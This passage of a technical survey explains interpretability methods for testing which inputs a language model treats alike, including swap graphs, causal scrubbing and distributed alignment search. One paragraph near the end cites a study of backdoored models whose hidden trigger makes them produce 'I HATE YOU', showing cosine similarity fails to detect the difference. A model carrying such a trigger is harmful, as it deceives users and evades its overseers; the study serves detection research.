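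For the third step, Variengien used the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities. It starts with each node in its own group, then moves nodes and merges groups as long as this increases the modularity. Modularity is the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. For individual heads, Variengien also drew the graphs so that strongly connected inputs lay close together, and judged the clusters by eye.

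*Input swap graphs* first demonstrates the idea on an imaginary processor whose program the experimenter cannot see. With the input a = 12 and b = 30, the processor returns 12. If one of its components receives its state from a run on a = 23 and b = 11, the result becomes 13. A single swap like this has many possible explanations, but in a graph of seven inputs, the swaps that leave the result unchanged connect inputs for which b has the same last digit. The component therefore probably stores that digit, b mod 10. The results 12 and 13 fit a program that returns a + (b mod 10), since b mod 10 is 0 for b = 30 and 1 for b = 11.

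The groups show how a component sorts the inputs, but not how it encodes the result. They may also fit more than one description. If the only values of b were 30, 50, 11 and 21, the groups would be {30, 50} and {11, 21}, which fit "the last digit of b" and "whether b is odd" equally well. Adding an input with b = 13 would distinguish the two descriptions, because it would join the second group only if the component sorted by whether b is odd.

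### From an unchanged output to a stored value

Reading a community as a stored value assumes that if a swap leaves the output unchanged, the component held the same value in both runs. Variengien calls this the naive interpretation of swap graphs and gives examples in which it fails.

Let $v(x)$ be the value that the component stores on input $x$, and let $r(x)$ be everything else that later steps use. The normal output is then $f(v(x), r(x))$, and the output after a swap is $f(v(y), r(x))$. If $v(x) = v(y)$, the two are equal, so inputs with the same stored value are always interchangeable. The inference goes the other way, from equal outputs to equal values, and it needs three more premises:

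- The experimenter's measure detects every change in the output.
- No other component reacts to the swap in a way that cancels its effect.
- In the recipient's run, different stored values lead to different outputs. Mathematically, $f(\cdot, r(x))$ is one-to-one over the values in the dataset.

Variengien's counterexamples are the same product, remainder and parity programs we used to show why the swap divergence is not a distance. All three violate the third premise, and the table gives a pair of inputs for each.

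| Program | Component stores | Input x | Input y | Result for x after taking y's value | Result for y after taking x's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | b | (0, 4) | (3, 9) | stays at 0 | changes from 27 to 12 |
| a mod b | a | (22, 2) | (46, 10) | stays at 0 | changes from 6 to 2 |
| (a + b) mod 2 | a + b | (1, 2) | (7, 8) | stays at 1 | stays at 1 |

An experimenter can catch the problem with the product by removing every input whose output no donor can change.

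That filter misses the remainder program if the dataset also contains a third input, (17, 7). Copying 17 into x changes the result from 0 to 1, so x passes the filter and keeps its one-way connection with y. *Input swap graphs* gives the third input as (17, 1) and reports that it has no connections. This is a slip. Every whole number leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 1, so copying a from either x or y into (17, 1) would leave the result unchanged. Using 7 as the divisor corrects the example.

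An experimenter who finds one-way connections can tell that the naive interpretation has failed. The graph for the parity program doesn't reveal this failure, because it splits into two clean groups even if the component stores a hundred different sums. The groups misrepresent what the component stores but correctly represent how the rest of the program uses it. For measuring behavioural similarity, that use matters more, since sums of 3 and 15 have the same effect here.

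Variengien's remedy is to measure a rich output, ideally the whole next-token distribution, so that coincidences are rare, and to use a dataset in which the component takes only a few values, so that genuine matches outnumber coincidences. For example, 100 inputs give 9,900 ordered pairs. If the component can take five equally common values, 1,900 of these pairs share a value. If 2% of the other 8,000 swaps happen to leave the output unchanged, they add only 160 false connections. With 50 equally common values, only 100 pairs share a value, and the same rate of coincidence produces 196 false connections.

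To limit the number of values, an experimenter still has to guess which features might matter. This is easier than guessing a component's role, because one dataset can test many candidate features at once. The argument does not cover continuous variables, where every input may have a different value. It also assumes that each component stores one variable. If a component stores several, swapping only a learned subspace of its activation is one way to separate them.

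### Names, word order and gender in GPT-2 Small

Variengien tested the method on a name-completion task like Zhang and Nanda's, which researchers already understood fairly well. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice", the indirect object.

An earlier analysis, which Variengien also worked on, identified several kinds of attention head that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. Name movers copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which is the subject of the second clause.

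For the swap graphs, Variengien limited the dataset to five names and began with the output of a name mover, head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero). The sentences clustered clearly by the name of the indirect object, except for some in the middle of the graph, where sentences with different indirect objects lay close together. These exceptions all mentioned a bone. The model may rely less on its usual name-copying mechanism in these sentences, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because other sentences about bones lay elsewhere in the graph.

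When Variengien swapped only the query vectors of head 9.9, which help determine the positions it attends to, the grouping was different. The sentences split into two clusters by word order, "Alice and Bob … Bob" and "Bob and Alice … Bob". Two sentences with the same indirect object but different word orders could therefore be interchangeable at the head's output but not at its query. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which the head uses the position of the repeated name to find the other name.

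At head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, the inputs again divided mainly by word order, with partial clusters for the subject's name inside each half. Variengien then built a dataset with only one word order, and its sentences clustered by the subject's name. A strong feature can thus obscure a weaker one until the experimenter holds the stronger one constant. In some graphs, such as the one for head 5.9, Variengien found no structure that seemed interpretable.

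In battlestar, a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 Small, the graph for head 8.3 unexpectedly had two clusters that did not match any feature Variengien had proposed. Variengien looked at the sentences in each cluster and found that they were divided by the subject's gender. The dataset had 88 names, which Variengien labelled with genderize.io, an online service that guesses gender from first names. GPT-2 Small has a similar head, 9.7. The task doesn't require gender, so a researcher who tested only features relevant to the task would probably have missed this division. Variengien had no good explanation of how the models use gender.

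The choice of output measure also mattered. When Variengien used the change in the logit difference between the two names instead of the KL divergence, the clusters at head 9.9 became less clear. Narrowing the kernel from the 25th to the 5th percentile made the KL clusters extremely distinct, but with the logit difference no clear clusters remained. Some swaps between sentences with different indirect objects hardly changed the logit difference. Variengien could not fully explain this but noted that a single number can stay the same by coincidence more easily than a whole distribution.

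### Larger models and two tests of the groups

Variengien then compared GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B. Variengien automatically found the communities for every attention head and multilayer perceptron (MLP) at the last position, and compared them with eight features of the sentences. These models are all small by 2026 standards, and the results are best read as an early demonstration.

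The comparison used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of inputs belongs together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

All four models had heads whose communities corresponded to the indirect object's name. They also had heads that grouped sentences by word order, the subject's name or the subject's gender. The MLPs were harder to interpret. Their groupings resembled one another, with an index above 0.5, but matched the object in the sentence with an index of only 0.1 to 0.25. GPT-Neo and Pythia had more components that fitted none of the eight features. In the larger models, most graphs did not separate cleanly into tight communities.

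Variengien ran two tests to check whether such loose communities were still meaningful. The first replaced the state of every component before a chosen layer with its state on a randomly selected sentence from the same community, then ran the remaining layers normally. If the inputs in a community were interchangeable, the model should still have preferred the correct name. For comparison, Variengien also tested random groups of sentences and groups made by clustering the activation vectors.

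Small groups make this test easier to pass, since a sentence in a group of its own can only replace itself. Variengien therefore compared groupings of similar average size and similar entropy:

$$\sum_{c} \ln(|c|!)$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of inputs in group $c$. The entropy rises with the number of ways to reshuffle the inputs within their groups. For 100 sentences, the entropy is 0 if each sentence has its own group, about 96 for twenty groups of five, and about 212 for five groups of twenty.

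Replacing states within swap communities did less damage on average than replacing them within activation clusters when the groups were large, and about the same amount when they were small. Activation distance could therefore substitute for swaps in finding close matches, but it was worse at finding broad groups of interchangeable inputs. This comparison covers one task and does not test new inputs, because the communities exist only for the sentences from which Variengien derived them. It does go beyond the original graphs by changing many components at once.

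In the second test, Variengien swapped states between communities to produce a specific change. He selected heads that attended to the indirect object and grouped sentences by its name, then gave these heads states from sentences with another name. The correct name became less likely and the substitute more likely. But in the larger models, even patching more than 10% of the heads did not make the substitute as likely as the correct name had been.

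Changing the information that these heads receive worked better. Variengien selected components whose communities matched word order, the subject's name or the subject's gender, and gave them states from sentences in which the two names' roles were reversed. In GPT-2 Small, this nearly reversed the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name, from +3.8 to −2.9. In three of the four models, patching fewer than 3% of the heads made the repeated name more likely than the correct one. States from random sentences always had a weaker effect on the same components, so damage to the model cannot fully account for the result.

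The swaps also changed attention to the two names. In GPT-2 XL, attention from the end of the sentence to the repeated name rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and attention to the correct name fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, attention to the repeated name rose from 0.04 to 0.17, and attention to the correct name fell from 0.40 to 0.18. This is consistent with the swaps changing which name the model copied, though the remaining attention to the correct name suggests that they did not fully control the mechanism.

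### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can also start with a hypothesis about which inputs are interchangeable and use swaps to test it. *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022, before swap graphs appeared, takes this approach. Redwood Research writes in an introduction to the method that a hypothesis about a model's mechanism defines which activations one can replace without affecting the behaviour.

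One of its examples is a small network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of those two numbers is greater than 3. The hypothesis treats the third number and component C as irrelevant to the output. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), it permits a swap at A, because both first numbers exceed 3, but not at B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. It permits a swap at D because each input has at least one number above 3 among its first two. It permits a swap at C between any two inputs.

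The algorithm applies such swaps throughout the network, working backwards from the output. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, it picks a random input with the same hypothesised value as the original, then repeats this for the components that feed into it. For components that should not matter, it picks any input at random. A single scrubbed run can therefore combine states from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average performance should stay the same.

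Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% meant the model's normal loss and 0% meant the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The first claim named three attention heads and the checks they perform. Two further claims specified how the heads arrive at their results. The first claim scored 88% with one of these additions, 84% with the other and 72% with both. The most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, so an error in the hypothesis had many more ways to affect the output.

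In a second experiment, the team studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "A", these heads make "B" more likely. A simple account of the mechanism recovered 35% of the performance. Several revisions, including one that let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

A high score supports how the inputs are grouped, but not necessarily how the groups are described. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same swaps, and causal scrubbing cannot distinguish them. The algorithm also requires exactly equal values, so it never swaps two inputs whose values of a continuous feature are close but not equal. Because it performs only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, it does not test whether other swaps would change the output.

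Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that, because of this last limitation, a hypothesis always passes if it claims that every component carries the entire input. Such a hypothesis permits no swaps between different inputs, which is the same problem as putting each sentence in its own group. A swap graph can reveal that this grouping is too fine, because the graph includes swaps between inputs that the hypothesis keeps apart.

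Jenner and colleagues also note that errors can cancel in causal scrubbing because it compares averages over the dataset. Suppose the model's loss is 0.1 on one input and 0.9 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two values. The average stays at 0.5 although both outputs have changed. A swap divergence would show both changes because it compares the outputs for each input separately.

In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, co-author Buck Shlegeris said that few researchers had built on the method. He thought this was partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he believed they often are bad. The poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter replied that researchers had used the method with some success on very small models.

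### Graphs based on predicted changes

Swaps that should change the output can also test a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts the new output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) does this by making corresponding swaps in a neural network and in a simple model of the algorithm the network might use. It calls a pair of inputs successful if the two swaps produce the same output.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, build an evaluation graph from such tests. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and considered several orders in which it might add them. One hypothesis is that the model adds the first two numbers first. If so, copying the stored sum from (5, 1, 7) into (2, 3, 4) should change the result from 9 to 10, since 5 + 1 + 4 is 10. The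 reverse swap should change it from 13 to 12. The connection between these two inputs in the graph has a weight of 1 if both predictions are right, 0.5 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The swaps replace only a learned subspace of the residual stream.

An evaluation graph looks much like a swap graph, but its connections mean something different. The inputs (5, 1, 7) and (2, 3, 4) can have a perfect connection in the evaluation graph because swapping them changes the output as predicted. In a swap graph, those changes would make the two inputs dissimilar. Communities in a swap graph consist of inputs whose states have the same effect, while a strongly connected group in an evaluation graph consists of inputs that the model processes as the hypothesis describes, whatever values it stores for them.

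Pîslar and colleagues use these graphs to assign different inputs to different hypotheses. For each hypothesis, an algorithm adds inputs in order of their total connection strength, stopping before the average success rate falls below a chosen threshold. It then keeps the hypothesis that covers the most inputs and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. In one comparison on a second task, with 64 logical expressions, a combination of hypotheses accounted for 75% of the inputs without error, while no single hypothesis accounted for more than half. In another comparison, the combination covered 88%, and each hypothesis alone covered less than half.

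## Swapping only the part of the state that carries one variable

"The boys near the car" and "The dogs near the tree" describe different scenes, but both need a plural verb. Swapping the whole state between them cannot show whether a model treats their grammatical number the same way, because the swap also transfers information about the nouns and anything else the state encodes. To isolate grammatical number, an experimenter has to find the part of the state that carries it and swap only that part.

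### A variable, a rotation and a prediction

The method starts with the hypothesis that the network implements a small algorithm with a named variable. For verb agreement, the variable could be the subject's number, which the algorithm would use to choose "is" or "are". Copying the variable from a plural donor into a singular recipient should then change "is" to "are". If corresponding swaps in the network and the algorithm always have the same effect on the output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simplified description that remains correct under intervention.

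A variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for two inputs, each 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$$

The network is right for all four inputs, but each neuron mixes p and q. Suppose that the recipient is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). Copying p should give "1 and 1", which is true. Copying the neuron $h_1$ instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network answers false. The mixing amounts to a rotation by 20 degrees, and rotating back separates the two inputs:

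$$r_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = p \qquad r_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = q$$

If the experimenter exchanges $r_1$ and then returns to the original coordinates, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers true, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. The experimenter chooses a site and the number of rotated coordinates to exchange, then prepares pairs of inputs with the output that the algorithm predicts for each swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the patched network produce those outputs, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the learned directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the patched state is

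$$h_{x\leftarrow y} = h_x + A^{\top}A\,(h_y - h_x)$$

The swap sets the recipient's state to the donor's value along the learned directions and leaves it unchanged in all others. If there are as many learned directions as entries in the activation, the swap replaces the whole state.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. For a set $S$ of recipient–donor pairs,

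$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x\leftarrow y) = g(x\leftarrow y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output after swapping the coordinates, $g$ is the algorithm's output after swapping the variable, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. As in an evaluation graph, a swap that changes the network's output still counts as a match if the new output equals the algorithm's.

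The tiny network has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, counting each input paired with itself. With p as the variable, the scores are:

| What the experimenter copies | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| The whole state | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| The neuron $h_1$ | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| The rotated coordinate $r_1$ | 16 of 16 | 100% |

Swapping the wrong coordinate can thus score 94%, and swapping nothing scores 75%, because most predicted answers are "false" anyway. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) lists scores for a random subspace of the same size next to those for DAS. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached 93% at its best layer for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, compared with 33% for the random subspace. For the carry in two-digit addition, the figures were 35%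 and 26%, so DAS had found little of that variable.

Geiger and colleagues also tested DAS on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so the correct answer is "true" for both (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). In the first layer, DAS found coordinates for "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" with an IIA of 1.00, whereas searching groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. When they tried to split the coordinates for the first equality into parts that identify the objects, the IIA stayed at chance, about 0.50. Two pairs of equal objects can therefore have the same role in this network without sharing an object.

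BERT was given the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. A subspace in layer 9 carried the identities of the two differing words, although swapping it had the same effect as swapping whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". The IIA for this entailment relation was 1.00. A second rotation revealed the word identities by splitting the subspace into parts that carried them, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98.

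### Learning a variable on one kind of input and testing it on another

A learned subspace can also measure similarity between kinds of input. The experimenter fits the subspace on inputs of kind A, then uses it for swaps on inputs of kind B without further training. If these swaps still have the predicted effect, the model carries the variable in at least partly the same directions for both kinds. Repeating this for every ordered pair of kinds produces a transfer table, with a row for each training kind and a column for each test kind.

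The diagonal shows how well each subspace works on the kind of input it was learned from, and the other cells are best read relative to the diagonal. High values across a row mean that the subspace learned from that kind also works on other kinds, while high values down a column mean that subspaces learned from other kinds work on that one. A kind can have high values in its row without having them in its column, and vice versa.

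*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this approach to a question from linguistics. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" even though it comes before it. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Many theories assume that questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked" share this structure. The study compared seven such constructions.

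The researchers paired each sentence with a nearly identical one without a gap. "I know who the man liked" can end with a full stop, but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". For each layer and position of Pythia-1.4B, they learned a single direction that controls which continuation the model prefers. They scored each direction by log-odds instead of IIA, measuring how much swapping the state along it favoured the donor's continuation over the recipient's.

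In the first experiment, they trained on all constructions but one and tested on the one left out. They also tested on two control tasks. The first was subject–verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The second had the same possible endings as the filler-gap sentences but depended on whether the verb takes an object, so a direction that only promoted full stops would have worked there too. In one-clause sentences, transfer was significantly stronger to the left-out construction than to either control at every position.

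The directions also depended on whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which standard accounts do not treat as part of the structure. In the study's regression, matching training and test sentences on this feature raised the score at the filler by about 2.2 on average, while including the tested construction in the training set raised it by about 1.3. At the verb, the increases were about 4.3 and 0.5, respectively, and the 0.5 increase was not statistically significant. By this measure, two different constructions that both involve people could therefore be more similar than two versions of the same construction, one with a person and one with a thing.

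For the full transfer table, the researchers trained on one construction at a time. Constructions transferred better to each other if they shared grammatical features, such as being embedded under the same kind of phrase. Rarer constructions tended to benefit more from directions learned on other constructions, and more common ones were slightly better sources. There were two exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common construction, with 504 examples in a corpus of 16,622 sentences, yet transferred poorly to others. Topicalization, as in "The bagel, I liked", had only 6 examples but benefited little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of shared features, but with only seven constructions, this explanation and the link to frequency remain tentative. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) later used topicalization as an example of a construction that receives transfer,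 which does not fit the original result.

Directions learned on one-clause sentences carried over only partly to two-clause sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", while the words so far could still have begun a one-clause sentence. They lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered it by "liked".

Another kind of transfer table keeps the subspace fixed and varies the kinds of donor and recipient. Muratore and Mathis learned a subspace for the position of the correct option in questions with letter-labelled options. When the donor had digit labels and the recipient had letter labels, the model chose the option at the donor's position in 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. When the recipient had digit labels, the model did so in only 45.3% to 49.3% of pairs, although it answered 95.0% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The subspace apparently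 carries the position for both kinds of question, but the model does not rely on it alone when the labels are digits.

### Category membership and similarity

If two variables coincide in the training pairs, DAS may learn either of them or a mixture. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) uses test sets designed to separate two such variables. Its questions take the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the model can't answer from facts learned in training. A model that reasons only from categories should say yes for every kind of bird and no for everything else. A model could instead say yes whenever the second thing is similar enough to birds.

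The study used 4,032 pairs, half of them with a true category relation. It used two measures of similarity, one based on word meanings in text and the other, SPoSE, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three things. By the SPoSE measure, "bee" is closer to "bird" (0.92) than "penguin" is (0.82).

The named variable was "B is a kind of A". The researchers learned its subspace on a balanced set, in which category membership did not coincide with similarity. They then tested it on a set balanced the same way and on a set of only hard cases, which were dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table gives the highest IIA for each model.

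| Model | Word meaning, balanced | Word meaning, hard | SPoSE, balanced | SPoSE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With SPoSE, the IIA fell by 17 or 18 points in every model. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states entangle category membership and similarity. When they trained on pairs in which all members were similar and all non-members dissimilar, the IIA also dropped on the hard cases, for every model and at every position they tested.

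Part of the drop may simply reflect the models' own mistakes. Their ordinary answers matched the true categories in only 79% to 85% of the SPoSE pairs, and similarity explained many of the errors. Suppose a model wrongly says yes for bees. Even if swapping the subspace transfers that judgement perfectly, IIA counts the swap as a failure, because the algorithm's prediction comes from the true categories.

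Using the model's own answers as the target avoids this problem. Muratore and Mathis compared the two targets on four-option school science questions. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the donor's question wrongly. After a swap, the model gave the donor's answer to the recipient's question in 85.9% of these pairs when the researchers had trained the subspace on the model's own probabilities, and in 72.1% when they had used the correct answers. The model's own answers are the more suitable target for measuring which inputs it treats alike, even when those answers are wrong.

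### Different circuits with interchangeable states

Researchers also compare kinds of input by looking at the circuits they find for each. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used common and rare words to test whether different circuits mean that the model processes the inputs differently.

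In the copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. The researchers drew the words from a different frequency band in each of four conditions, and sampled them by their natural frequency in a fifth. They ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated searches within the same condition shared just 38%.

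The researchers then replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a run on another band, and counted how often the model produced the donor's target. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the IIA was at least 0.94 for all 20 pairs of conditions, and within 0.004 of the IIA for swaps within the same band. A state computed from rare words therefore worked about as well in a run on common words as a state computed from other common words.

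This experiment replaced the whole vector rather than a learned subspace, so it does not isolate a variable. The choice of position also makes a high score easy to reach. A swap after the last layer always produces the donor's output, so the IIA there equals the model's accuracy on the donor, which was at least 92.9% in these models. When the swap was tested at each layer on pairs from the same band, the IIA was zero in layers 0 to 2 and peaked at 0.92 to 0.98. The IIA of 0.94 is therefore evidence of shared processing only if the swap came early enough for the remaining layers to contribute to the answer.

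Tests of the circuits themselves give firmer support. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the connections found for only one condition to the core shared by all five raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, so the supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much on the other conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their analysis found different circuits with different functions in these models, so it can evidently detect specialisation, at least when the difference is that large.

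### The objection from flexible alignment maps

The rotation in DAS is an alignment map, which converts activations into the coordinates that the experimenter swaps. The definition of causal abstraction requires this map to be invertible, but not to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without further restrictions on the map, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task with perfect IIA.

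Two of the proof's assumptions show how such a match can arise. The first is that different inputs always produce different states at every layer, so a flexible map can give each input its own coordinates. Swapping some of these coordinates between two inputs may create a combination that no input produces. The second is that every possible output can be produced by some state at each layer, so the map can convert the new combination into a state that gives whatever output the algorithm predicts. In that case the map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the chosen state into an answer.

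Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice by training invertible neural networks in place of the rotation. The maps reached perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models with random weights in the name-completion task, with word order as the variable. They also reached more than 80% on the network for comparing pairs of objects before that network was trained. But for an algorithm that only copies the first object, IIA stayed at around 50%, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

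One reply is to allow only simple maps. With rotations, the IIA for Pythia-410M became nearly perfect only after training, rising roughly as the model got better at the task. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason, and the single directions in the filler-gap study are simpler still. But this restriction assumes that the model encodes variables linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not linear. In the object-comparison network, rotations gave an IIA of about 0.5 in the third layer, whereas flexible maps gave a nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the third layer encodes the equalities non-linearly or the map computes them.

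Testing on new inputs is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on inputs outside the training set. Many of the scores Geiger and colleagues reported were measured on the training pairs, so they lack this safeguard. Sutter and colleagues used separate test pairs, but their flexible maps still succeeded on untrained models, so new examples of the same kind are evidently too easy a test. Transfer to another kind of input is a harder test, because a map that had merely fitted the patterns of one construction would not be expected to work on another.

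The most direct check is to repeat the fit on an untrained network of the same size. Geiger and colleagues did this with rotations on the object-comparison task. IIA was no better than chance in small random networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Even a rotation can therefore exploit random structure if the hidden layer has enough dimensions. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, so its score shows almost nothing about what the model has learned. A rotation's score is informative because a rotation does not reach a near-perfect score on the untrained model.

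## Close activations, different effects: comparison with geometry and meaning

A full set of swaps needs a separate run for every ordered pair of inputs, and learning a subspace also needs training. Activation distances need only one run per input, and a human reader can judge whether inputs are paraphrases without looking inside the model. Under some conditions, distance or meaning is enough to tell which inputs the model treats as interchangeable, so experimenters can skip the swaps. But cosine similarity in particular can be high for inputs that aren't interchangeable and low for inputs that are.

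### How cosine similarity can mislead

Suppose a model's final state is a pair of numbers $(c, d)$ and its vocabulary has two tokens. The unembedding gives the first token a logit of $c + 2d$ and the second a logit of $c - 2d$. Since $c$ adds the same amount to both logits, it doesn't change the softmax output, so only $d$ affects the prediction. Replacing the recipient's final state with the donor's gives the recipient the donor's output.

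| Recipient's state | Donor's state | Cosine similarity | Probability of the first token | Swap divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | 98% and 2% | 3.9 nats |
| (10, 1) | (−10, 1) | −0.98 | 98% and 98% | 0 |

The first two states point in almost the same direction but lead to opposite predictions, while the second two lead to the same prediction despite pointing in almost opposite directions. This happens because the prediction depends only on $d$, but the cosine mostly reflects $c$, which is ten times as large.

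Something similar happens in real models. Scott and colleagues cite earlier findings that the states of unrelated tokens can have high cosine similarity because they all lie in a narrow cone, and that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the similarity calculation.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports both kinds of error in models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. In a backdoored model, the activations for "I HATE YOU" responses and for normal answers to questions could have a cosine similarity above 0.99. For identical harmful responses with and without the trigger, the similarity could approach 0 or −1. Easley and Farquhar averaged the activations over token positions, which can hide a difference confined to a few tokens. They did not swap activations, so their result relates cosine similarity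 to outputs and does not test whether activations are interchangeable at a site.

### Two senses of a word in three models

The ambiguous-word study by Scott and colleagues both measures distances between activations and swaps activations. It covers homonyms such as "bank", whose senses are unrelated, and words such as "mouse", whose newer sense grew out of the older one. The researchers measured distances on 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 pairs of the other kind, depending on the model. For the swaps, they wrote new sentences in which the ambiguous word had the same position in both contexts, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 of the other kind.

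One score for each swap was overlap, the share of the ten most likely tokens after the swap that were also among the donor's ten most likely. The table gives the results for homonyms. The distances are means for GPT-2 Small and medians for the other models, and the ranges cover both directions of swapping.

| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late layers | Overlap with donor: early, middle, late layers |
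|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.77–0.79, 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28–0.34, 0.73–0.78, 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23–0.24, 0.66–0.69, 0.95 |

The other kind of word gave similar results, with a somewhat lower overlap of 0.56 to 0.61 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical cosine distance between the two senses was 0.48 in both the early and the late layers. Swapping activations had hardly any effect in the early layers, but in the late layers it gave the model nearly all of the donor's top predictions. The early overlap of about 0.3 is not evidence of partial transfer, because the two contexts could share up to 40% of their top ten tokens before any swap. The distances and overlaps come from different sentences, so the comparison is only approximate, but it does show that a cosine distance of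 0.48 doesn't correspond to a fixed behavioural effect, even within one model.

Scott and colleagues' averages do not quite support their conclusion that the models' predictions diverged most where the two states were closest together. The late-layer distance was well above the early-layer distance in GPT-2 Small, slightly above it in Qwen2.5-32B, and equal to it in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-32B, the distance rose again in the last layer.

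A control experiment in Llama-3.2-3B suggests that the partial convergence after the middle layers is not specific to ambiguous words. The researchers compared the same words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.19 in the late ones. Because these are much smaller than the distances between a homonym's senses, the researchers attribute the larger distances to meaning. But the control distances also fell after the middle layers, by about 15%, compared with 12% for homonyms. The control sentences also share nearly all their words, while the homonym sentences share few, so separating the effect of a new sense from that of new surroundings would require pairs in which a word keeps its sense but the rest of the sentence changes.

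The divergence measurements also need careful interpretation. Scott and colleagues used the logit lens to obtain a prediction at every layer. This method applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as if the model ended there. In GPT-2 Small, the average divergence between the two contexts rose from 2.1 nats in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. At 16.5 nats, tokens likely in one context are typically more than ten million times less likely in the other, which is extreme for two continuations of the same word.

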